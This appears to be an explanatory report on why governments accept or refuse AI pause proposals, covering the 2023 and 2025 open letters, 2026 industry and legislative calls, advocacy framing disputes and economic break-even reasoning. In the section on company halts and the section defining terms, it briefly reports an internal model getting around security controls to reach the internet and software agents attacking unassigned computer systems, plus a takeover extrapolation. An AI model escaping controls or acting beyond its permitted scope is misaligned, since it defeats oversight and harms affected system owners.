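# Why governments accept or refuse AI pause proposals: catastrophic risk, economic cost and timing

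## What AI pause proposals ask for and how governments have answered

An AI pause proposal is a request that companies or governments temporarily stop the development of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners brought the idea to wide public notice in March 2023. By late 2026 legislators had written versions of it into bills, while the heads of the leading AI companies were asking only for a slower pace. All of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. A company trains such a model by using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust a neural network until it predicts its training data well. Most proposals target training because it is expensive and happens in a few very large buildings, which an inspector can find more easily than a research idea.

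### What would stop, for how long, and on whose orders

People use "pause" for several different requests, and a government could grant one while refusing the others. Strictly, a *pause* is a temporary halt to training or developing AI systems above a stated level of capability or computing power, while work below that level continues. The best-known request, made in 2023, was for companies to stop voluntarily for at least six months and for governments to step in if they did not.

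A *slowdown* deliberately reduces the pace of AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for one in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress." His plan has no end date. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with much the same access as employees, and check that it had taken enough time to make its models safe. Companies in democratic countries would agree common limits with government help, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A person can therefore favour a slowdown and oppose a pause, and a poll question that combines the two will not record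 that person's view accurately.

A *moratorium* is a halt that a government imposes or the parties agree to, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A conditional moratorium has no end date, so whoever judges whether the conditions are met decides how long it lasts.

Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, which nobody has yet built. A new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The bill would also place a moratorium on advanced AI development until the agency was running and had set clear rules. Its definition of superintelligence is wide, covering any system that can match human performance "across a broad range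 of domains or tasks". Amodei already describes AI as surpassing people "in domain after domain", so lawyers could argue that the permanent ban covers models not much stronger than those of 2026.

A *data-centre moratorium* is a local, state or national halt on building the large computing sites that AI uses. A council or legislature usually sets how long it lasts. Planning authorities enforce the halt on construction, but AI training continues in existing buildings.

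### The March 2023 letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months, while other AI research continued. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors; failing that, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

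The letter also listed longer-term measures for governments: new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, certification, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Institute named GPT-4 as the threshold but gave no figure for computing power and no test an inspector could use to tell whether a half-trained model had passed it.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on launch day, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, signed, as did the economist Daron Acemoglu and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear among the prominent names. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged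 that pranksters had added false names after the letter leaked early, and that not every signatory agreed with everything in the letter.

No government imposed the moratorium. On 29 March, the day the letter made the news, British ministers published a white paper on AI that they had written beforehand. They chose to rely on existing regulators and put off legislation, and in November they hosted an international summit on AI safety. In the United States, the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July. In October President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model known at the time had used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. European legislators were already negotiating the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021.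 In April several members of the European Parliament responded with their own letter, in which they shared the concern and asked for a summit. The Act became law in 2024. It requires makers of the largest models to test them and report serious incidents, but does not stop them from training new ones.

Governments took up parts of the letter's longer-term list but did not act on its call for a halt. Much of their work on the list was under way before the letter, and nobody can say how much the letter added.

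The laboratories did not adopt the pause either. In April, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. In May, during the six months the letter had asked for, Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a rival company, xAI, in July.

Critics responded to the letter quickly. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with industry funding, told reporters that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the computer in the *Terminator* films. He also argued in ITIF's *AI's Great "Pause" Debate* (2023) that a pause would forgo large economic benefits and let China gain an advantage. Amodei raised a different objection in 2026. He thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because the models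 of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He heads a company that kept training models, and he does not address the signatories' other purpose, which was to give regulators time to catch up. His objection does not apply to slowing down now, as he acknowledges.

### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would lift only if there were a scientific consensus that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". Compared with the 2023 letter, this conditional moratorium targets a future technology, and companies could go on selling and improving their existing products. The statement does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, or how anyone would establish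 a consensus or measure buy-in.

It drew a wider range of signatories. The Future of Life Institute later reported in a newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed, including eight Nobel laureates, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who served under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. No national government adopted the prohibition.

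### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 much of the pressure came from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 laboratory employees sent a letter to the US government (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and on a Saturday in September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The White House replied with a voluntary accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Sanders and Casar bill came out between the two events, and an Associated Press report in Fortune said it was unlikely to pass (*'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026).

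In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in the law. The government holds that nations should agree on a principle of human control (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Then, at the turn of December, VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day (*Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's summary of that column, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), gives details of the American reply.

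| Date (2026) | Who asked | What they asked for | Official answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1,134 laboratory employees | Government means to pace AI development | No new law | Stanciuc; AIAIAI.FYI |
| 12 September | The four biggest laboratories | A slower pace, without a halt | Trump, 13 September: critics raise "things that won't happen"; 29 September: voluntary accord | Berkowitz; Stanciuc; Mascellino |
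| 23 September | Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence; a pause until a regulator is running | No new law; long odds in a Republican Congress | Fortune; AIAIAI.FYI |
| 18 November | House of Commons committee | Attention to a missing "power to stop" | Prime minister, 30 November: an international principle of human control | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; Prime Minister's Office |
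| 30 November to 2 December | Amodei, with parallel calls from other company heads | A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next; possible state power to block training | White House adviser David Sacks: "regulatory capture" | AIAIAI.FYI |

Sacks used "regulatory capture" to mean rules that serve the large firms they are supposed to restrain, since small developers would find the costs harder to bear. In September he had given CBS News a different reason, saying in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears were "becoming a panic".

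As of early December 2026, no national government has adopted a pause on frontier training. The American accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but creates no legal duty. In the UK, a Conservative MP asked whether ministers had discussed with Washington a possible power to halt AI development. The minister's reply of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026) listed monitoring, testing of models before deployment and work through the G20, but neither backed nor rejected a halting power. In September, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on a New York Times report, found governments elsewhere "debating, drafting and waiting".

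Only companies have halted frontier training. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic has put off pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of developing its next model, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies admit they lose ground to competitors by slowing down.

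### The terms of the argument

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. For instance, an AI system might help a small group make a virus that kills millions. *Near-term harm* is harm people already see or expect soon, such as a higher electricity bill after a data centre opens nearby.

*Framing* is the choice of which danger, cost or comparison to put first in a message. A campaigner can ask for the same six-month pause "to protect jobs" or "to prevent extinction". The 2023 letter used both kinds of danger, in four questions that begin with propaganda and lost jobs and end with loss of control of civilisation. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about and vote on, as distinct from what they think of it. AI has low salience for someone who tells a pollster that it should slow down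 but votes on food prices.

Officials who turn down a pause often call catastrophic risk speculative, a word with at least three meanings. It can mean unlikely, as in Trump's phrase "things that won't happen". It can mean unprecedented, since no AI system has ever seized control of a country. Engineers do plan for unprecedented events, though, such as the first serious accident at a new kind of plant. It can also mean hard to measure. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent is making a judgement without a record of past cases, so a finance ministry cannot treat that number like a figure for road deaths. None of these meanings implies the others, so a danger that is hard to measure may still be quite likely.

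Amodei says the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI and governments regulate it. If that is right, there is no fixed probability for officials to wait for, because the policy under debate would change the risk.

The incidents of 2026 changed this dispute but did not settle it. In July a large group of OpenAI's software agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable group that behaved just as badly could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. A sceptic can accept the facts about July and still reject that extrapolation.

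### The puzzle

In polls, majorities favour slowing AI down, but national governments keep declining to order a halt. Some advocates blame the message and say campaigners should lead with harms people can already see. Other advocates hold that only the threat of catastrophe can justify a halt, so talk of everyday harms leads to more limited laws. A third explanation is that economic cost, rivalry with China and well-organised companies determine the outcome whatever the message. A fourth view is that governments were right to refuse, because a pause would have cost more than it was worth or would not have worked. The last explanation is that governments act in the short periods when a visible incident, a ready proposal and political will coincide, and that pause campaigners have not yet had all three at once.

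## Two views among advocates: lead with everyday harms, or with catastrophe

Campaigners who want governments to slow or halt AI disagree about which harms to raise first. Some would begin with jobs, children and mental health, which people already worry about. Others would begin with the warning that AI could kill everyone, and they regard a campaign about jobs as a diversion. Both camps mostly share the fear of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for starting with near-term harms, but they also think the warnings of extinction are sound. They disagree with groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about which message will get a law passed.

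### Why warnings of extinction might not move people

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, start from how much voters care about AI. When few voters rank an issue highly, organised interests usually decide it, and the AI industry is well organised in Washington. In a June 2025 Seismic Foundation survey, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Campaigners therefore have to make people care more about AI before they can win anything, and Trippenbach and colleagues give several psychological reasons why extinction is the wrong subject for doing that.

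People avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, which people hold off by clinging to what they already believe. Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone would then dismiss the message and perhaps trust more firmly that new technology usually works out. But the evidence for the theory is weaker than this argument implies. Klein and colleagues (2022), working across 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants, could not reproduce one of its classic findings, that Americans who have just written about their own death react more strongly to criticism of their country. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled the results of 127 papers on appeals to fear and found that frightening messages generally do change attitudes and behaviour, more so when they include something the listener can do.

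People also underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. After two years, the system could complete tasks that take 64 hours, but someone who pictures steady growth adds an hour every four months and expects only seven. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and soon surpass people, felt unrealistic to the public despite attracting press attention. The bias may well explain why people think the danger is far off, but it is a poor reason to talk about jobs instead, since forecasts of mass unemployment depend on the same exponential growth.

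People also lack personal reference points for catastrophe. They remember information better, and engage with it more, when they can connect it to themselves. A parent can picture a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but people have seen superintelligence only in films, and the paper raises the concern that films make the subject look like entertainment. It also addresses a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected both opinion and policy. The paper responds that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it weakens the argument considerably, because it means people can engage with a threat to everyone once something has made it imaginable. Journalists have begun to use comparisons to help readers imagine an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)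 invited readers to picture Boeing's head of safety announcing, before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

Research on psychological distance also supports leading with everyday harms. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance* (2010), Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman argued that people picture an event more abstractly the further it is from them in time, place, likelihood or the kind of person it affects. A higher electricity bill next month is close in all four respects. Extinction caused by a machine that nobody has built is remote in time and seems unlikely, although it would affect the listener. People have little reason to write to a legislator today about a harm they picture only vaguely.

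The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. In August 2025 news spread that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped. Searches for "AI regulation" rose too, after staying near zero through the previous two years of open letters and summits. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are a rough guide to public concern. Recent, vivid events also come to mind easily when the harm is not small. Since OpenAI's software agents attacked other people's computer systems in July 2026, people can fairly easily think of an example of AI escaping human control.

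Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies how people respond to climate change, argued in a 2006 paper on why global warming did not yet scare people that they have a *finite pool of worry*, so when one concern grows, others shrink. Argentine farmers, for example, worried less about political risks as they worried more about the climate. If that holds for AI, people would have to worry less about rent and illness to worry about extinction, whereas a message about jobs addresses a worry they already have. Critics of extinction warnings used similar reasoning in 2023 to argue that such talk distracts from existing harms, a claim that researchers have since tested. Evidence for the theory is mixed. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same Britons before and during the Covid pandemic and found that their concern about climate change did not fall.

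Weber also described a *single-action bias*, in which people who have taken one step against a danger tend to stop worrying about it. This is a problem for advocates who plan to begin with near-term harms, because after a ban on chatbots for children, voters might no longer be concerned enough to support larger measures.

Trippenbach and colleagues say that all of this is inferred from other subjects. In their own test of messages on 1,063 Americans, jobs and children ranked highest and extinction lowest, but the test could not show which mechanism, if any, produced that order.

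The weaker part of their case is the step from public anger to protection against catastrophe. They expect pressure from parents, workers and others to add up to "policy demand". In their account, politicians would respond with safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers to address catastrophic risk. They accept that the process could stall at parental controls and warning labels. None of these measures stops a company from training a model. The testing, audits and transparency rules would give a government the inspectors and records it would need to enforce a halt, but somebody would still have to persuade it to order one.

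### The argument that "pause" is bad politics

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, uses the example of English housing to argue that campaigners can pursue a pause without asking for one. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, the most effective opponent of building in England, helped shape a planning system in which developers must show that a project serves the public interest, and many projects fail. It does not ask for a halt to construction. Clare proposes that governments similarly require AI companies to prove that their models are safe, with audits, economic and environmental assessments, and compensation for people who lose their livelihoods. If no company could meet the requirements for a while, development would stop even though nobody had campaigned to stop it.

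Readers who replied to Clare's post doubted the comparison, because housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies and governments don't fear falling behind China in housebuilding. Campaigners against nuclear energy also opposed the technology by name. One reader argued that extreme demands make moderate ones respectable, as when Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net zero emissions by 2025 and a target of 2050 became mainstream. Another pointed out that Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, was already asking companies to prove their systems safe. Asking for a pause and asking for proof of safety are more alike than Clare's title suggests. If nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, a law requiring proof is a pause, and opponents in the industry would quickly realize this.

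Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* made a harsher version of the argument in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national data-centre moratorium. Leicht addresses readers who already fear catastrophe and argues that they should still oppose a pause. Support for a pause comes from the populist left and the populist right, and ideas that unite those two groups seldom get 60 votes in the US Senate. Moderates gain by denouncing the idea, because it is an easy way to show that they are not against technology. Some Democratic senators denounced it within hours of the bill's introduction.

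If a bill did pass, Leicht expects the people worried about jobs, energy and the power of technology companies to write it, since they have more voters and better lobbyists than the people worried about extinction. They would take the domestic halt, which they could announce before an election, and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power and talent would then move abroad. Leicht also doubts that the pause movement helps moderates by making them look reasonable, because no moderates were proposing a milder version of a pause. That was a fair description in the spring, but it has been less accurate since September, when the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. Nobody has shown, though, that campaigners for a pause made it easier for them to do so.

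Leicht's prediction about who would write the bill also counts against starting with near-term harms, because a coalition that forms around jobs will probably write a bill about jobs.

### The case for stating the danger outright

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent two decades on the technical problem of controlling advanced AI before turning mainly to policy and public advocacy. It wants an international shutdown of frontier AI development. In late 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a US Senate forum that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving the problem of how to control it.

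In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI explained why it states the danger bluntly. It argued that legislators make concessions to build majorities, so a bill that starts out modest will end up even weaker. MIRI wrote that legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if they come to understand this central truth", which is that the technology would kill everyone, including their own children. It added that many organisations already offered a milder version of this message and hardly anyone offered the full one.

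ControlAI, which lobbies legislators in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, gives the argument from cost in more detail. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call for an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). They admit that a ban would significantly slow general-purpose AI and forfeit economic and military advantages, and that its backers would have to bribe or pressure countries that refused to join. At each stage somebody will suggest a half-measure that sacrifices less, and a minister who expects extinction has a reason to refuse it that a minister who merely dislikes AI lacks. Andrea Miotti (2026) writes in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that without real conviction, countries "will not bear the real costs".

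The group applies this to its own staff, and Miotti and colleagues count it as a failure if staff spend time promoting job loss or autonomous weapons as issues. They cite environmentalism as a warning, because the movement took in everyone with warm feelings about nature and became very popular, yet still opposed nuclear power, which would have cut emissions. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same movement as a model, because separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into a lasting political agenda. Both descriptions have some truth. Rich countries passed strong laws against pollution that people could see and smell, and for decades did far less about the climate. That record is a reason to doubt that concern will spread from visible harms to distant ones, but it doesn't show whether blunter talk about the climate would have done better.

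Some advocates also argue that hiding one's real views damages trust. Leahy and Gabe, in a forum post from late 2023, accused many people who work on AI safety of privately wanting all progress towards human-level AI to stop while publicly endorsing milder policies. They called this lying, and said it also hurt those who did speak openly, who kept hearing that most people in the AI safety community disagreed with them. Commenters objected that backing a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. That seems right, provided the person admits to wanting $20 when asked. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made a more practical argument for openness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that if people believe everyone may die but ask for annual paperwork, listeners sense that something is wrong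 and suspect another motive, such as protecting large companies from competition.

ControlAI has faced that suspicion. In its first year it campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings). A critic commenting on Alfour (2026), *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, guessed that the campaign's real purpose had been to slow AI down. ControlAI maintains that the campaign was sincere, and it has since dropped every subject except extinction.

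The camps disagree most sharply about what ordinary people can take in. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging" with the message. Alfour says that persuasion is the easiest step and that most politicians have never heard the argument. Either view can explain why years of warnings produced no mass movement, since people may have heard and turned away, or few may have heard anything clear. ControlAI's briefings of legislators offer some evidence. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three signed a statement acknowledging the concern about extinction, after others had predicted that none would.

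García Martínez's method is less blunt than the theory. She first hands legislators the 2023 statement in which leading scientists and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and lets them read the names. If she opened by asserting the risk herself, a listener would ask why anyone should believe a lobbyist. She then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe. This gives politicians who cannot imagine superintelligence a familiar example, such as a bridge inspection, so their lack of personal reference points matters less than it first appears.

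PauseAI takes a position between the two camps. It openly calls for a pause and warns of extinction, but its website also lists lost jobs, fake media and concentrated power. Miotti would leave out those other harms, partly for fear of what else a general anti-technology coalition might ban if it won.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and the demand for regulation

The best-known research on why people want some dangers regulated more strictly than others supports the advocates who lead with catastrophe. Starting in the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked Americans to rate hazards ranging from bicycles to nuclear power. Slovic described the results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, people scored 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, including whether exposure is voluntary, whether the effects are immediate and whether many people could die at once. Many of these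 scores rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related measures to a few underlying dimensions.

Slovic called the most important dimension *dread*. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, potentially catastrophic and a threat to future generations. The other main dimension was *unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called "unknown risk". A hazard scores high on this if it is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Unfamiliarity had less effect on the demand for regulation, but it helped explain why a small accident with a new technology could cause great alarm, since people took the accident as a sign of worse to come.

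AI that escapes human control would score near the top on nearly all of these characteristics, and a higher electricity bill near the bottom. Trippenbach and colleagues expect dread to make people avoid the subject and unfamiliarity to leave them indifferent. In Slovic's data, however, the more people dreaded a risk, the more strictly they wanted it regulated, and some unfamiliar technologies still alarmed them. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power, which is high on both dimensions, first out of 30 risks, while experts ranked it twentieth.

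The research does not settle which harms advocates should lead with. Slovic compared different hazards rather than different descriptions of the same hazard, and many of the raters were students or members of civic groups. Their answers to a researcher also don't show whether they would lobby a senator. People may want strict rules for AI when a pollster brings it up but never think about it otherwise, in which case Slovic is right about demand and Trippenbach and colleagues are right about salience. Slovic's finding also partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues' choice of subject, because harm to children can be fatal and involuntary and so scores fairly high on dread. The experts in Slovic's studies judged risks largely by annual deaths, a figure nobody has for extinction by AI.

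### What each view predicts

The defeat of California's SB 1047 can seem to support both views. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. It passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction. One drafter concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a milder one might have become law. Soares concluded that it had been too mild for politicians to understand its purpose, since national figures were talking about China and protecting big companies. In *A case for courage*, he concedes that the veto doesn't show which of them was right.

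| What to look at | If near-term harms are the better start | If only catastrophe can justify a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and support for a halt to frontier training | Talk of jobs and children raises support at least as much as talk of extinction | Talk of extinction raises it more, even if talk of jobs wins more signatures on AI in general |
| Laws about children or jobs | Legislators extend them within a few years to cover testing of frontier models | The laws stay narrow and public pressure fades |
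| Legislators after a blunt briefing | They avoid the subject or sign something that costs them nothing | Some accept a cost, such as voting against their party |
| Supporters who learn what a halt would cost | Those who came because of jobs stay | Those who came because of jobs leave, and those who fear extinction stay |

It would help to know whether people respond to an accident by asking for a fix to the particular fault or for a stop to the training of stronger models. Counting petitions will not settle which view is right, because a petition about chatbots and children can succeed without bringing a halt any closer. A rise in alarm after an accident will not settle it either, because both camps expect one.

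Both views would be weaker if officials understood and believed each message but still refused a halt because of what they would lose from it.

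## The view that costs, rivals and organised interests decide

A minister can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still refuse to pause it. A pause would slow growth before the next election, the companies affected would know exactly how much money they had lost, and another country might keep developing the technology. On this view, campaigners who argue about which danger to mention first are working on the wrong problem, because officials face the same losses whichever danger they hear about. Economists and political scientists developed most of this reasoning decades ago, while studying trade unions, subsidies and car safety.

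### Who pays, who gains and who organises

The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Everyone benefits from a victory, including those who did nothing to win it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. If a pause were worth $1,000 to each of 340 million Americans, a donor whose $100 raised its chance of passing by one in ten million would bring the country an average benefit of $34,000, but the donor's own share would be a hundredth of a cent. A chipmaker that expected to lose $10 billion from the same pause could spend $1 million to lower its chance of passing by one in a thousand, which would save the company $10 million on average.

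Olson concluded that large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members benefits that outsiders can't get, as unions and professional associations do. Small groups organise more easily, and sometimes one member has so much at stake that it pays the full cost. The theory doesn't explain well why people campaign out of conviction, as PauseAI's volunteers do, but it is better at explaining why an industry association usually has more money than they do.

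In the 1970s the political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning from groups to policies. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on nearly everyone.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: employers and unions fight over strike law | Client politics: sugar growers win import quotas and shoppers pay slightly more |
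| **Benefits go to nearly everyone** | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers pay for safety standards | Majoritarian politics: most people pay for state pensions and most receive them |

Policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits are hard to pass, because the losers organise while the winners barely notice. Wilson thought they pass when a "policy entrepreneur" speaks for the unorganised public, often with the help of a scandal or a crisis. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in 1966, after General Motors admitted hiring detectives to investigate him.

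A pause mostly resembles the car safety standards. A few AI developers, chipmakers and investors would bear the largest losses, while the benefits would go to everyone alive, including foreigners who can't vote in American elections, and to people not yet born. But some of the losses would be spread widely too. Pension savers own shares in AI companies, and patients may be waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. Opponents of a pause can therefore claim to speak for ordinary people, which carmakers found harder to do in 1966.

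The two sides also disagree about where AI rules belong in Wilson's table. When David Sacks accused the companies of seeking regulatory capture, he was describing client politics.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause costs 1% of a year's GDP and that society values avoiding a catastrophe at 30 years of GDP. The pause then breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 ÷ 30, or about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.97%. Thirty years of GDP is a low value to place on avoiding extinction. American agencies value a life saved at about $13 million when they assess regulations, and at that rate the US population is worth well over a century of US GDP.

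A politician weighs a pause differently, because its whole cost arrives during the current term, while much of the danger may come later. If only a fifth of the risk falls within the term, the pause has to cut the total risk by about 0.17 points for the politician to break even. Voters also tend to reward relief after a disaster more than prevention. If they give credit for only a twentieth of the loss averted, the required cut rises to about 3.3 points.

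The risk reduction needed to justify a pause is larger if a rival does not join it. Suppose that half of the risk comes from the rival's laboratories, so a pause at home removes only half as much risk as a joint pause would. A politician who pauses alone then breaks even only if a joint pause would cut the risk by 6.7 points. If falling behind costs the country another 1% of GDP, that figure doubles again.

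| Assumptions, each added to the last | Cut in risk a joint pause must be able to achieve (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Society pays 1% of GDP and counts the whole benefit | 0.03 |
| A fifth of the risk falls within the politician's term | 0.17 |
| Voters credit a twentieth of the loss averted | 3.3 |
| The rival carries on, so a pause at home removes half as much risk | 6.7 |
| Falling behind costs another 1% of GDP | 13.3 |

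If the rival carries on and the country loses its lead, a pause breaks even for society when it cuts the risk by only 0.13 points. The politician's break-even point is a hundred times higher, entirely because of the term of office and voters' failure to give credit for a pause. Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk by one point could therefore be right that the country should pause alone, and still advise against it if the president wants to win elections. However, if the rival uses the pause to take the lead and builds more recklessly than the country that stopped, the pause could raise the total risk, and then no value placed on survival would justify it.

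The calculation leaves out politicians who would accept defeat to prevent a catastrophe, and those who do not want to die in one. Its result also depends heavily on timing. If the danger is as close as Amodei thinks, nearly all of it falls within the current presidential term, and the 3.3 points in the third row fall to 0.67.

Wording could still matter under this calculation. A message that persuaded voters to credit a quarter of the averted loss instead of a twentieth would lower the politician's threshold by a factor of five. People who think incentives decide the outcome assume that campaigners cannot raise that share much.

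### How much of the American economy depends on AI

The 1% cost is a guess, but American data for 2026 suggest it is about right. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, revised up from a first estimate of 3.4%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision partly to investment in AI.

Official statistics have no separate line for AI, so economists estimate its share of growth. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve Board add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade, because a server made abroad adds nothing to American output. They estimate that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly a third, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's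 boost to GDP* (2026). Their estimate includes office computers and software that have little to do with AI, and leaves out the networking equipment inside data centres. Other economists' estimates are lower. An analyst at the research firm Pantheon told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 points of average growth of 2.5% over the first three quarters of 2025.

These estimates measure what the *increase* in AI spending adds to growth. That contribution would fall to zero if companies held their spending steady, and turn negative if they cut it. The investment firm Apollo expected the largest data-centre operators to spend about $646 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, around 2% of US GDP. Some of that money buys imported chips, and some is unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the value of Amazon's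 property and equipment at the end of 2025. Companies could also keep building data centres for the models they already sell during a pause on frontier training, though they might want fewer data centres.

The effect on share prices could matter as much as the lost construction. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, argues that stock market gains are driving consumer spending, so households would probably spend less if AI shares fell. *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, estimates that a fall of about 7% in the main American share index between June and December would leave household wealth flat for the year and cut GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point.

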